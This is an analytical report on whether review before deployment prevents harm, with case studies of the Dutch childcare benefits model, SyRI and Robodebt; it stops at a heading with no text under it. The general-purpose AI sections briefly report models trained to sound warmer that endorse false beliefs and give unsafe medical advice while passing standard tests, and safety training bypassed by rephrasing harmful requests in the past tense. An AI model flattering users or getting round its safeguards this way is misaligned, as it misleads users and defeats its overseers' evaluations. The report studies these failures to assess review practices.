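# Does review before deployment catch serious harms? Evidence from public-sector risk scoring and general-purpose AI

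## What pre-deployment review is, and when it can be said to have caught a harm

Pre-deployment review is the checking governments and companies do on an automated system before they put it to use. It includes legal advice, written risk assessments, tests, outside audits and small trial runs. Some places require it by law. Federal institutions in Canada, for example, must publish an impact assessment and the findings of peer review before they launch a system that assists or replaces an official's judgment, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Companies that build AI models have mostly done it by choice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and found that most such efforts were still voluntary. Officials and developers hope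 to find a serious harm while preventing it only means changing a plan, but it is hard to determine how often they succeed.

Deployment means first use on real cases for a public-sector system, and release to customers or the public for a general-purpose AI model. Developers commonly run a new model inside the company before release, which counts as internal use rather than deployment. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public.

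### Risk scores and general-purpose models

A benefits office that receives thousands of applications cannot check them all by hand. Risk scoring gives each application a number that estimates how likely it is to be wrong, and officials check the ones with the highest numbers. The office uses the model only for this task and only on its own applicants.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 30 of the applications are wrong. The model flags 24 of the 30 wrong applications (80%) and 97 of the 970 correct ones (10%), which is decent by most standards. Officials then have 121 people to look into, and about four in five of them did nothing wrong. There are so many of these false positives because correct applications outnumber wrong ones by about 32 to one, so even a small share of them is a lot of people. If 200 of the 1,000 applications had been wrong, the same model would have flagged 160 of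 them and 80 correct ones, and only a third of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

The score is still useful because 24 of the 121 applications it flags are wrong, while 121 picked at random would be expected to include only three or four. The harm to the 97 applicants flagged wrongly depends mostly on what the office does next. Having a clerk reread the form would harm them less than stopping their payments.

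A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, can be instructed to do almost any task, so there is no fixed set of applications in which to count errors. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) decline to set any numerical standard of fair outcomes for such models because developers may not foresee many of the uses when they build them. They also distinguish the provider, which makes a model available, from the deployer, which builds it into a product. For example, Klarna, a payments company, runs a customer assistant on OpenAI's models. OpenAI can test the model before release, but Klarna knows who its customers are and what they ask.

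### The forms that review takes

An agency gets legal advice on whether the law allows what a system will do. An impact assessment is a broader written analysis, made in advance, of the system's purpose, legal basis, risks and safeguards. British equality law similarly requires public bodies to consider a policy's effects on protected groups before they finalise or implement it. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) explains that the main way to enforce this duty is to take the body to court.

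A bias test compares a system's errors across groups of people. In the invented office, suppose that half of the 970 correct applications come from citizens and half from recent immigrants, and that 24 of the false positives fall on citizens and 73 on immigrants. An immigrant who filled in the form correctly is then three times as likely to be flagged as a citizen who did the same. You cannot see this difference in the overall accuracy figure. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) rated bias tests as the better established method, though limited in scope. Advance assessments like Canada's came from other fields, and the two organisations wanted evidence that they suit algorithms.

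Developers of general-purpose models rely on other tools. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave. Unlike a fixed set of questions, red-teaming lets testers change their approach as they learn how the model responds. Developers publish much of this work in a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks.

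In an outside audit, somebody other than the system's maker evaluates it. Bengio and colleagues also use "audit" for internal reviews, while *AI auditing* (2024) reserves the word for evaluations that are independent of development and serve to hold somebody to account. Outside evaluators of general-purpose models include the private organisations METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

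A pilot is limited use of a system on real cases to decide whether to go further. Pilots are hard to classify because they can hurt real people, but they count as review as long as the decision to go further is still open. It is not always clear that a pilot meets this condition. For example, the city of Pittsburgh experimented with a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public learned that it existed (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024, *The Fall of an Algorithm*).

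### Four steps from review to prevention

A pre-deployment review can prevent harm only if four things happen: the review takes place, it examines what would cause the harm, it finds the problem, and someone with the power to stop or change the system acts. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time.

Quite often nobody does the review. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these. Some of those systems may never have been used on a real case, since 167 of the 433 were still experimental. But the auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their own systems as low risk, which lets them skip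 the review without breaking a rule.

A thorough review can also miss a harm by testing for the wrong thing. Checking a fraud model's error rates will not reveal that the office has no legal right to stop payments based on a score. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that many of the objections would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. Critics of a surveillance tool, for example, may object to the surveillance itself. Raman and colleagues similarly distinguish harm at the level of the model, the system around it, and society. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a bias test on the model will show that. But whether those mistakes end up in a court transcript, and whether anyone corrects them, depends on how the court works.

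Something similar happens with general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a reviewer who looked only at those scores would have approved them.

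*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) suggests that reviewers who look for problems will find many. The paper, by people who have carried out several hundred audits and assessments, reports material problems in every system they examined for it, including misleading headline figures and bias that remained after protected characteristics were removed from the data. The institutions using the systems had missed these problems, in several cases because nobody had run the relevant analysis. However, auditors have an interest in showing that audits work, and a list of problems does not show how many led to serious harm.

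A clean result is much less informative. Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk is not necessarily low because testers did not find it, and that red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. One finding they cite shows how much testing can miss: researchers got past models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense. *Audit Cards* (2025), drawing on experience in other industries, observes that companies under evaluation also have strong incentives to game the evaluation and to shape the published account of it.

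Last, somebody has to act on what the review finds. The best evidence on this comes from health impact assessments, which governments have written for decades. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* collects the research on whether they changed anything, and the results conflict. One analysis of 135 assessments worldwide found little sign that health concerns made it into the plans. Work on 47 assessments in Australia and New Zealand found that 65% led directly to changes in policy, and 94% of the 45 authors questioned felt that theirs had made a difference. Authors tend to judge their own work generously, so the 65% deserves more weight, and it is a respectable share. Perhaps advance assessment can change decisions in some governments but is mostly paperwork in others.

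For AI the link is weaker still. *AI auditing* found that AI audits, unlike those in more mature industries, do not consistently lead to recalls, redesigns or new rules. The UK AI Security Institute has a strong technical reputation, but it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no tie to regulatory action, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute report summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. Without one, the company that wants to release a model usually decides whether to act on a bad test result.

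So a review has caught a harm only if all four steps happened. If an adviser describes the danger in a memo and nobody acts on it, the adviser has found the danger, which matters for deciding who was to blame, but the people affected are no better off. A harm also doesn't count as caught by review if a journalist or a judge stops a system that is already running.

### Why the cases cannot give a success rate

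Estimating the percentage of harms that review catches would mean going through the four steps for each of a few dozen systems. The nearest thing to such a collection is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), which covers automated government systems that were cancelled or paused in six countries and regions. Of the 61 cases it found, three ended during development, nine after a pilot, and 31 after the systems had gone into use. The other 18 were bans or moratoria imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition, though the researchers suspected that some police forces had already tried the technology.

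Excluding bans, 12 of the 43 systems (28%) were stopped before full use. This is not the share of harmful systems that review catches, because the 43 exclude harmful systems still in use and cancellations that left no public trace. Redden and colleagues relied on experts' tips and keyword searches, and they report that it was difficult to find out where officials had decided not to go ahead. A department that drops an idea after a discouraging assessment has no reason to announce it. Cancellations after launch are much more visible. Of the 31 late cancellations, 17 involved critical press coverage, and 18 followed a government review or a legal challenge.

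Johnson and colleagues met the same difficulty in a different form. Most of the abandoned systems among their 40 cases were dropped after deployment, but the researchers had chosen cases partly for the amount of public documentation, which scandals generate. Few owners explained why they had abandoned a system.

Databases of AI incidents do not fill the gap. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on press reports, nearly all in English, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that such data reflect reporting habits more than how often harm occurs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters: somebody has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick it up and judge it in scope. Ten thousand small, wrong deductions from the incomes of poor households may well be left out,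 even though a chatbot's shocking answer to one articulate customer would probably be included.

Counting quiet cancellations would therefore raise the success rate of review, and counting slow harms that nobody has traced to a system would lower it. Without knowing which group is larger, we cannot tell whether the known cases make review look better or worse than it is. A complete public register of systems would help, but only 5% of the 433 Dutch systems were in the national register. Canada's rule about publishing before launch is useful, but it seems to leave out any system that an agency drops before launch.

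Even a full register would not show what would have happened without review. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests may have prevented serious harm, or novices might have failed with or without the safeguards. Similarly, a city that shelves a risk score after poor test results never learns whether the score would have seriously harmed anyone, or whether a caseworker would have noticed the problem early.

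Cases can still show how a step fails, and that it sometimes succeeds. To do so, a case needs a good record of the review or must be the clearest known example of some outcome, and eight cases meet one or the other condition. Four are public systems: the Dutch childcare benefits model, used for years without a prior assessment; Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, where lawyers saw the flaw before launch; Smart Check, Amsterdam's score for welfare applications, which satisfied its reviewers and then failed in a pilot; and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses on reports of child neglect and which is still in dispute after an unusually open review. The other four concern general-purpose models: an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o; experiments that compare tests before release with behaviour afterwards; Anthropic's Claude Mythos;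 and the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Organisations that open their files have probably reviewed more carefully than those that don't, so the open records may make review look somewhat better than it is, and the scandals have the opposite effect.

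## The Dutch childcare benefits model: years of use without a prior assessment

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of working parents. The poorest families get back up to 96% of what they spend and the richest about a third, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The state pays in advance, and the tax authority later works out the correct amount and reclaims any excess. This leaves room for fraud. In one notorious case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. In April 2013, under political pressure to get tougher, the tax authority began using a risk score to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check, and it continued until November 2019.

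The childcare benefits scandal grew out of these checks and others like them. Tens of thousands of parents had to repay money they were entitled to, often after officials had wrongly accused them of fraud. Older accounts usually put the number of families between 26,000 and 35,000. By the latest official count, 69,000 people applied for redress and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as harmed, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government has set aside €11.7 billion to compensate them, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*. The 43,000 include people who came under suspicion in other ways, and the count does not separate out those whom the model flagged.

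### How the model picked applications to check

The fullest description of the model is in a letter that the finance ministry sent to parliament after the scandal broke (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Before each monthly payment, the tax authority used the model to score all its draft decisions from 0 to 1. A high score meant that the application probably contained a mistake, intentional or not. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, as many as staffing allowed that month.

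Tax authority employees built the model in 2013 from a list of possible indicators and a set of old applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The software looked for indicators that separated the two groups. If it found, for example, that mistakes were more common when a family lived more than 10 kilometres from its childcare, it would raise the score of every family beyond that distance. Other indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. A small personal contribution to the childcare bill often raised the score considerably, because officials had found more mistakes among parents who paid little themselves.

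The model also kept learning while in use. When officials checked a flagged application, their verdict became a new example and shifted the weights of the indicators. The tax authority sensibly added some applications chosen at random, since a model trained only on applications it had flagged would learn little about the others. But the ministry concedes that officials wrongly cut benefits when parents had not sent in documents, or when the tax authority itself had failed to record them properly. These cases presumably went back into the model labelled as incorrect applications, and would have raised the scores of similar families.

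One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, while dual nationals with a Dutch passport counted as Dutch. The ministry says the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in the experience of staff, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. The second was at least as good a reason to help these applicants with the forms as to check them. The tax authority later improved its explanations, partly in other languages, and the ministry thinks this may partly explain why the indicator gradually stopped predicting anything. The tax authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, after five and a half years.

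When staff finally examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores, in late 2019, they found a disproportionate number of people without Dutch nationality, single parents, households with an income under €20,000 and families with several children in care. A 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, reported a similar pattern among the people the model had selected. These findings are weaker evidence than a bias test because they do not show how often each group's applications were wrong. Poor families receive the largest benefits, and more can go wrong in their applications. The ministry gave part of this explanation but added that it could not rule out bias.

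The official who checked a flagged application knew neither its score nor why it had been selected. Hiding the score has some merit, since an official who sees a 0.97 may keep looking until something turns up. But because the reason was hidden too, nobody who handled a family's file could notice that nationality had contributed to its selection. Amnesty International found that the tax authority also consistently refused to tell parents which information it thought was wrong or which evidence was missing.

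### How a flag became a debt

Being flagged was unpleasant but usually not ruinous by itself. According to the ministry, new applicants waited between one month and several months for their first payment, while existing recipients kept their old amount and waited only for any increase they had requested. Amnesty International describes the effect more severely, as a suspension of payments. Even the delays the ministry described could get a family with no savings into trouble. The worst harm came from the rules that applied once an official had found something wrong.

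Under the first of these rules, a missing signature on the contract with the childcare provider, or a late or insufficient personal contribution, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything the family had received and stop future payments.

Suppose a single mother's childcare costs €15,625 a year and she is entitled to a benefit of 96% of that, or €15,000. She should pay the remaining €625 but manages to pay only €500. If the tax authority had recalculated her benefit without the unpaid €125, she would have owed €120. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed the full €15,000. A rich family with the same bill and shortfall would have owed about €5,200, because its benefit covered only a third of the cost. The poorer family was also more likely to be caught, since a small personal contribution tended to raise the risk score.

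Officials could then mark a parent as a fraudster however small the mistake. If that parent had also received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking whether it was true. It did this to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster. Parents with this finding could not repay in instalments, so the mother in the example would have had to find €15,000 at once.

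The tax authority also had to show that its fraud checks brought in enough money to cover their cost, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage, and others whose relationships broke down under the strain.

### What a review in 2013 would have found

A review of the model would almost certainly have picked up the nationality indicator, since anyone who read the list of indicators could see it. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman, whose office handles complaints about government, questioned the indicator. After the tax authority explained it, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects. The obvious next step was to measure those effects, but the tax authority evaluated the model's technical performance,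 the handling of cases and the money recovered. It began reviewing the overall results in 2018 but did not do so properly until the end of 2019.

A review would have had much more trouble catching the harm caused by the repayment rules. The model was meant to find applications that contained mistakes, and the mother who paid €125 too little had made one, so flagging her was a correct prediction. Neither an accuracy test nor a bias test would have counted her as an error. In the previous section's invented benefits office, the people at risk were those whom the model flagged wrongly, but here even a correct flag could lead to financial ruin.

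Removing nationality from the model would have made the checks fairer, but about as many families would have gone through them. Staff numbers determined how many applications officials checked each month, so changing the indicators changed who was selected but not how many. Fewer foreigners and more Dutch citizens would have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

A broader impact assessment that covered what would happen to a family after it was flagged could have led reviewers to the repayment rules. Amnesty International argues that such an assessment, before and during use, would have enabled the tax authority to identify and reduce the risks. The claim that the authority would have identified the risks is plausible.

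It is doubtful that a warning before deployment would have been acted on, because later warnings achieved so little. In 2016 and 2017 four official advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious debt. In August 2017 a report by the national ombudsman on 232 families strongly criticised the tax authority and recommended compensation, but the government ignored the advice. A legal check would hardly have helped either, because the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A lawyer asked about that reading in 2013 could have called it sound.

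Still, a warning in early 2013 would have been much easier to act on than one in 2017, when the tax authority had years of decisions to defend. An assessment before launch would probably have removed the nationality indicator, and it might have brought the repayment rules to the attention of somebody who could change them. It is hard to believe it would have done more, given how keen politicians were to be tough at the time.

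### What the investigations concluded

Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the model's human-rights risks before using it. European data protection law has required a privacy impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data since May 2018, but managers did not adopt one for the model until March 2021. The tax authority had already stopped using the model in November 2019, because it needed the staff to handle a growing number of objections and complaints. Managers shut it down permanently in July 2020, partly because they had not described its privacy risks well enough.

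The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip in April 2017 that the tax authority was checking foreign applicants more often. When the regulator asked, the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019. The regulator published its findings in July 2020 in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It found three unlawful uses of nationality, two of them discriminatory: the indicator in the model and the use of nationality in searches for organised fraud. In one search, a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants who had it. The regulator later imposed a fine of €2.75 million, the trade publication Computable reported.

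A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, into Dutch anti-fraud policy more widely, reported in February 2024. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), held the cabinet, parliament and the courts responsible. This fits the point about repayment. Parliament had written and tightened the rules, ministers had demanded results and judges had approved the outcome, so the model was one part of a system that many people had helped to build.

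### SyRI: a warning on paper

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was another Dutch fraud-detection system. It linked records about people from different government bodies and flagged those who seemed likely to be cheating on benefits or taxes. The authorities used it only in areas they had designated as problem neighbourhoods. Unlike the childcare model, SyRI had its own legislation, which in the Netherlands requires official advice beforehand. The Council of State, which also advises the government on draft legislation, commented in 2014 that the decree covered so many types of data that it was hard to think of any personal information it left out. The government issued the decree with the list largely unchanged.

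In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found the safeguards too weak for such an intrusion, mainly because nobody outside could find out how the risk model worked or check it. The government stopped using the system after the ruling.

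So the advisers had seen a central part of the problem about six years before the court did, and the system went ahead anyway. Of the four steps set out earlier, SyRI failed at the last and the childcare model at the first. Legislation still made a practical difference, because campaigners could read the SyRI decree and take the state to court over it. The parents in the childcare affair did not know that a model had selected them, and a regulator did not officially establish that nationality had played a part until July 2020. The lawsuit stopped SyRI only after the authorities had used it on real neighbourhoods, but this was still quicker than the response to the childcare model.

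### Whether public bodies now assess first

Since the childcare benefits scandal, the Netherlands Court of Audit has reviewed government use of algorithms three times, and none of the reviews found that assessment was normal practice. In 2021 it found that government bodies used algorithms widely and often lacked measures against bias. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms, and only three met its basic requirements. The 2024 survey described in the previous section was no more encouraging. The three reviews covered different questions and systems, so they cannot show whether things are improving.

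The newest Dutch evidence is *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch cities for every impact assessment and bias analysis of the algorithms they had used since 2022 to detect fraud or profile people for risk, which are the systems most like the childcare model. Four cities (Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen and Utrecht) supplied documents, on eleven algorithms. Almere and Eindhoven replied that they used no such algorithms. Tilburg used some but had no assessments. Rotterdam published its documents without notice after seven months, too late for the study, and Breda and The Hague had still sent nothing when Bagchi finished writing.

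You cannot calculate the percentage of systems with an assessment from these responses, because the cities that answered are probably the better organised ones, and a city that sent nothing may still have the paperwork. The documents Bagchi received varied in quality. European law requires a city to ask its data protection officer, an internal supervisor, for advice on each such assessment. Bagchi often could not tell what the officer had advised, and sometimes could not tell whether anyone had asked. Several algorithms had a weak legal basis or none.

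Two of the cities had noticed the legal problem themselves, so it is hard to blame their actions on missing paperwork. Breda combined data to look for fraud and organised crime in poor neighbourhoods and sent officials on intrusive home visits. It continued against the advice of its data protection officer, knowing it had no legal basis. In Amsterdam, the minutes of an ethical review of an anti-poverty project record that staff were still looking for a legal basis and felt they were ahead of the legislator.

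The national algorithm register has grown. On 4 September 2025 it listed 1,074 algorithms, 662 of them from municipalities. But registration is voluntary, and cities decide for themselves whether an algorithm counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Breda and Nijmegen had registered nothing. The register's growth shows that more public bodies are willing to disclose something, but it is a poor guide to how many systems went through a review.

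Some agencies have skipped the most relevant test. Rotterdam, which used a model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations, and CNAF, the French family benefits agency, which scores households for similar checks, have both admitted that they ran no bias test. This is difficult to excuse on grounds of cost, because an agency that has investigated thousands of people already has records of whom it flagged, what it found, and each person's age and sex. Comparing false positives between men and women or young and old therefore takes little work. Testing for bias by ethnic origin is harder, because the law restricts what an agency may record about it.

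The Dutch tax authority had built its own model and could have tested it at any time. Many public bodies buy their models and depend on what the seller tells them. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a questionnaire that a coalition of American state and local governments asks AI vendors to fill in. Its 23 questions include how well the system performs and what data the vendor trained it on. Of 39 completed questionnaires, 21 contained no performance results, and most of those 21 named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. On training data, 22 received the lowest possible score. One vendor disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

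Vendors may have better evidence that they would show a serious buyer in private. The coalition publishes the answers in a searchable list, and several vendors told the researchers that they saw the form as a chance to advertise. Some officials reasonably treat a vague answer as a reason to ask more. But the buyer has to know what to ask, and both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. The coalition's own review mostly checks that the forms are complete.

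## Robodebt: a legal flaw found before launch and not acted on

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Unlike the Dutch childcare model, which scored risk, Robodebt calculated debts by a fixed rule. This report includes it because its review record is the fullest there is. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. The commission's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Anti-corruption investigators later re-examined the decisive months email by email.

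### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The tax office had separate figures from employers, but these often gave only a total for the year. Income averaging means dividing that total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. If nobody with a fortnightly income of A$1,000 can get any of the benefit, the department demands back all A$6,500 and adds a 10% penalty, for a total of A$7,150, even though she owes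 nothing.

Averaging also understates her income while she had a job, but she was not claiming then, so no underpayment offsets the debt. The method is reliable for people with steady pay. But Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first class-action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, thought it should have been obvious to senior officials that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

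Before Robodebt, Human Services used averaging only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Each year its officers picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for pay details. Under Robodebt the averaged figure stood unless the recipient disproved it. Some people had to account for pay from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. They planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years and expected to bring in about A$1.2 billion.

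### The advice of 2014

Human Services needed the support of Social Services, the department responsible for benefits policy and law. Officials from the two departments met in October 2014. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), two Social Services officials later testified that they had found the idea laughable, or bad enough to make them want to swear. They did not tell Human Services this, and its officials probably left thinking the concept was fine.

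They asked for advice. On 7 November a policy adviser replied that averaging "does not accord with legislation", that the debts could be wrong, and that the department could not risk letting one reach a tribunal. On 18 December an in-house lawyer gave the formal legal advice in a single, much softer sentence, writing that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". By then the Christmas shutdown had begun, and nobody told Human Services about the advice.

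Human Services staff ran a trial calculation on records from 2010–11 and found that averaging produced a debt in 94% of cases. They also calculated that averaging made debts about 13% higher, and listed this among the proposal's assumptions. On the checklist attached to the draft, staff ticked that the legal risk had been assessed and that the scheme needed no legislation. Investigators found no evidence that any of the department's lawyers had seen the draft.

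The objection reached Human Services on 20 January 2015, when Social Services sent it a written comment that its lawyers had confirmed that the method did not comply with the law. Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the proposal, passed this on to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Another manager drafted a rebuttal, arguing that no legislation set out how to calculate a debt, and asked two of his staff "hand on heart" whether there was any exposure. One replied that she did not think so.

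Human Services also had new advice from its own lawyers, dated 14 January, which did not mention the problem. Staff had asked three questions about online notices and about what the department could do if people failed to respond. They had not asked whether averaging was lawful, and the lawyers answered only the questions they were asked.

### How averaging disappeared from the Cabinet papers

On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent a minute (a short paper asking for a decision) to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister. It included advice from Social Services that the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison, who could have stopped the scheme, signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the policy and legislative changes.

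By 3 March officials had a new draft for Cabinet. They had removed every mention of averaging and legal risk, and had written that no legislation was needed and that the way of assessing income would not change. The Cabinet committee that decides on spending approved the scheme on 25 March, as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio.

The anti-corruption investigators concluded that Withnell had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would no longer involve averaging, while knowing that averaging would be central to it. Social Services then dropped its objection. The Royal Commission had been more doubtful that anyone closely involved was misled. Anyone who compared the two drafts could have noticed that the number of cases was still exactly 866,857 and that the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Without averaging, officers would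 have had to go back to contacting employers, and the department could not have handled nearly that many cases.

The two inquiries also disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he knew the scheme relied on averaging and should have asked why the advice on legislation had been reversed (quoted in Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought he probably had not noticed the reversal, because ministers had about six weeks of long budget meetings to get through and relied on the departments' checklists. It also accepted his evidence, confirmed by the officials it questioned, that he had never asked to avoid legislation. Morrison rejects all the Royal Commission's criticisms of him. The evidence that he acted honestly seems persuasive, but it is harder to accept that he had no reason to ask about the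 reversal, because he had signed the minute less than five weeks before the committee met.

Asking might not have been enough, though, because the Royal Commission thought Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, would have told him that Human Services had given up averaging. He would have had to know, or find out, that this was untrue.

### The 2015 pilot

Human Services began a pilot in April 2015 in which staff did by hand much of what the software would do later. Only about 40% of the people they wrote to made contact. This was a serious warning, because the department would average the income of everyone who did not respond, including people who had moved house and never saw the letter. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* reports that testing in the pilot found errors in 95% of cases, most of which overstated the debt.

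Staff at Human Services therefore had evidence that averaging was unreliable and that the scheme would apply it to most people. But the department did no proper evaluation before it launched the full online system in September 2016. The pilot hardly counts as review, because Cabinet had approved the scheme before the pilot began and the government had already counted the savings in its May 2015 budget.

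The department also put off testing the screens with users until 2017. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, it began sending 20,000 letters a week.

### The pause of January 2017

Within three months newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debt from a debt collector. There was also a report of a young man's suicide. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services explaining how averaging produced false debts. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

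The department paused the system that month, but only to repair it. According to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’: Civil and criminal prosecutions in Robodebt fallout*, the Royal Commission found that the minister, Alan Tudge, knew by then that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. He made improvements but was not open to changing its basic features. Tudge denies wrongdoing. The Royal Commission also found that the scheme would probably have ended if the minister for social services, Christian Porter, had promptly asked his department for advice on its legal basis.

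### The Ombudsman's report of April 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017, the first review by an outside body with the authority to ask for documents. When Ombudsman staff met Social Services on 16 January, Wilson did not mention the 2014 advice. Her department instead gave the Ombudsman new advice from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The new advice cited no legislation or case law.

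The Ombudsman's office pressed for any earlier advice and received the 2014 advice, along with an explanation that the old objection no longer applied because Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the figures. That was false, because the plan had always been to give people that opportunity. Social Services also withheld the instructions to the lawyer, which would have shown that the 2014 advice was about the same scheme.

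In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn criticised the planning, testing and communication but concluded that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt" (quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, 2017). His staff had doubts about the system's legality and had drafted a passage on it, which he left out. He told the Royal Commission that he could not reach a clear view either way.

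Glenn had been deceived, but he had both pieces of advice and could see that they conflicted. He could have sought outside legal advice or publicly recommended that the department do so. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission concluded that his investigation "did more harm than good". Ministers and officials cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful, and the online system resumed.

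### Why the advice of September 2019 was different

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, reached the same conclusion as the lawyer had in 2014. They set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove them. One member ruled on 8 March 2017 that the method was unlawful, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. Human Services corrected those people's debts but kept pursuing everyone else's. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not use them.

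In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The draft was never finalised or acted on. In March 2019, after a recipient had gone to the Federal Court, government lawyers told Human Services that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In April the Ombudsman's follow-up to the 2017 report announced "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019), but Human Services had persuaded the office to leave out the question of legality.

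In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, who acts for the government in its most important cases, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. Social Services' own staff had written essentially the same thing in November 2014. This time, a second recipient had a case before the Federal Court, and the government had to defend averaging in public or concede. It conceded, and on 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaging alone.

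### What the two inquiries found

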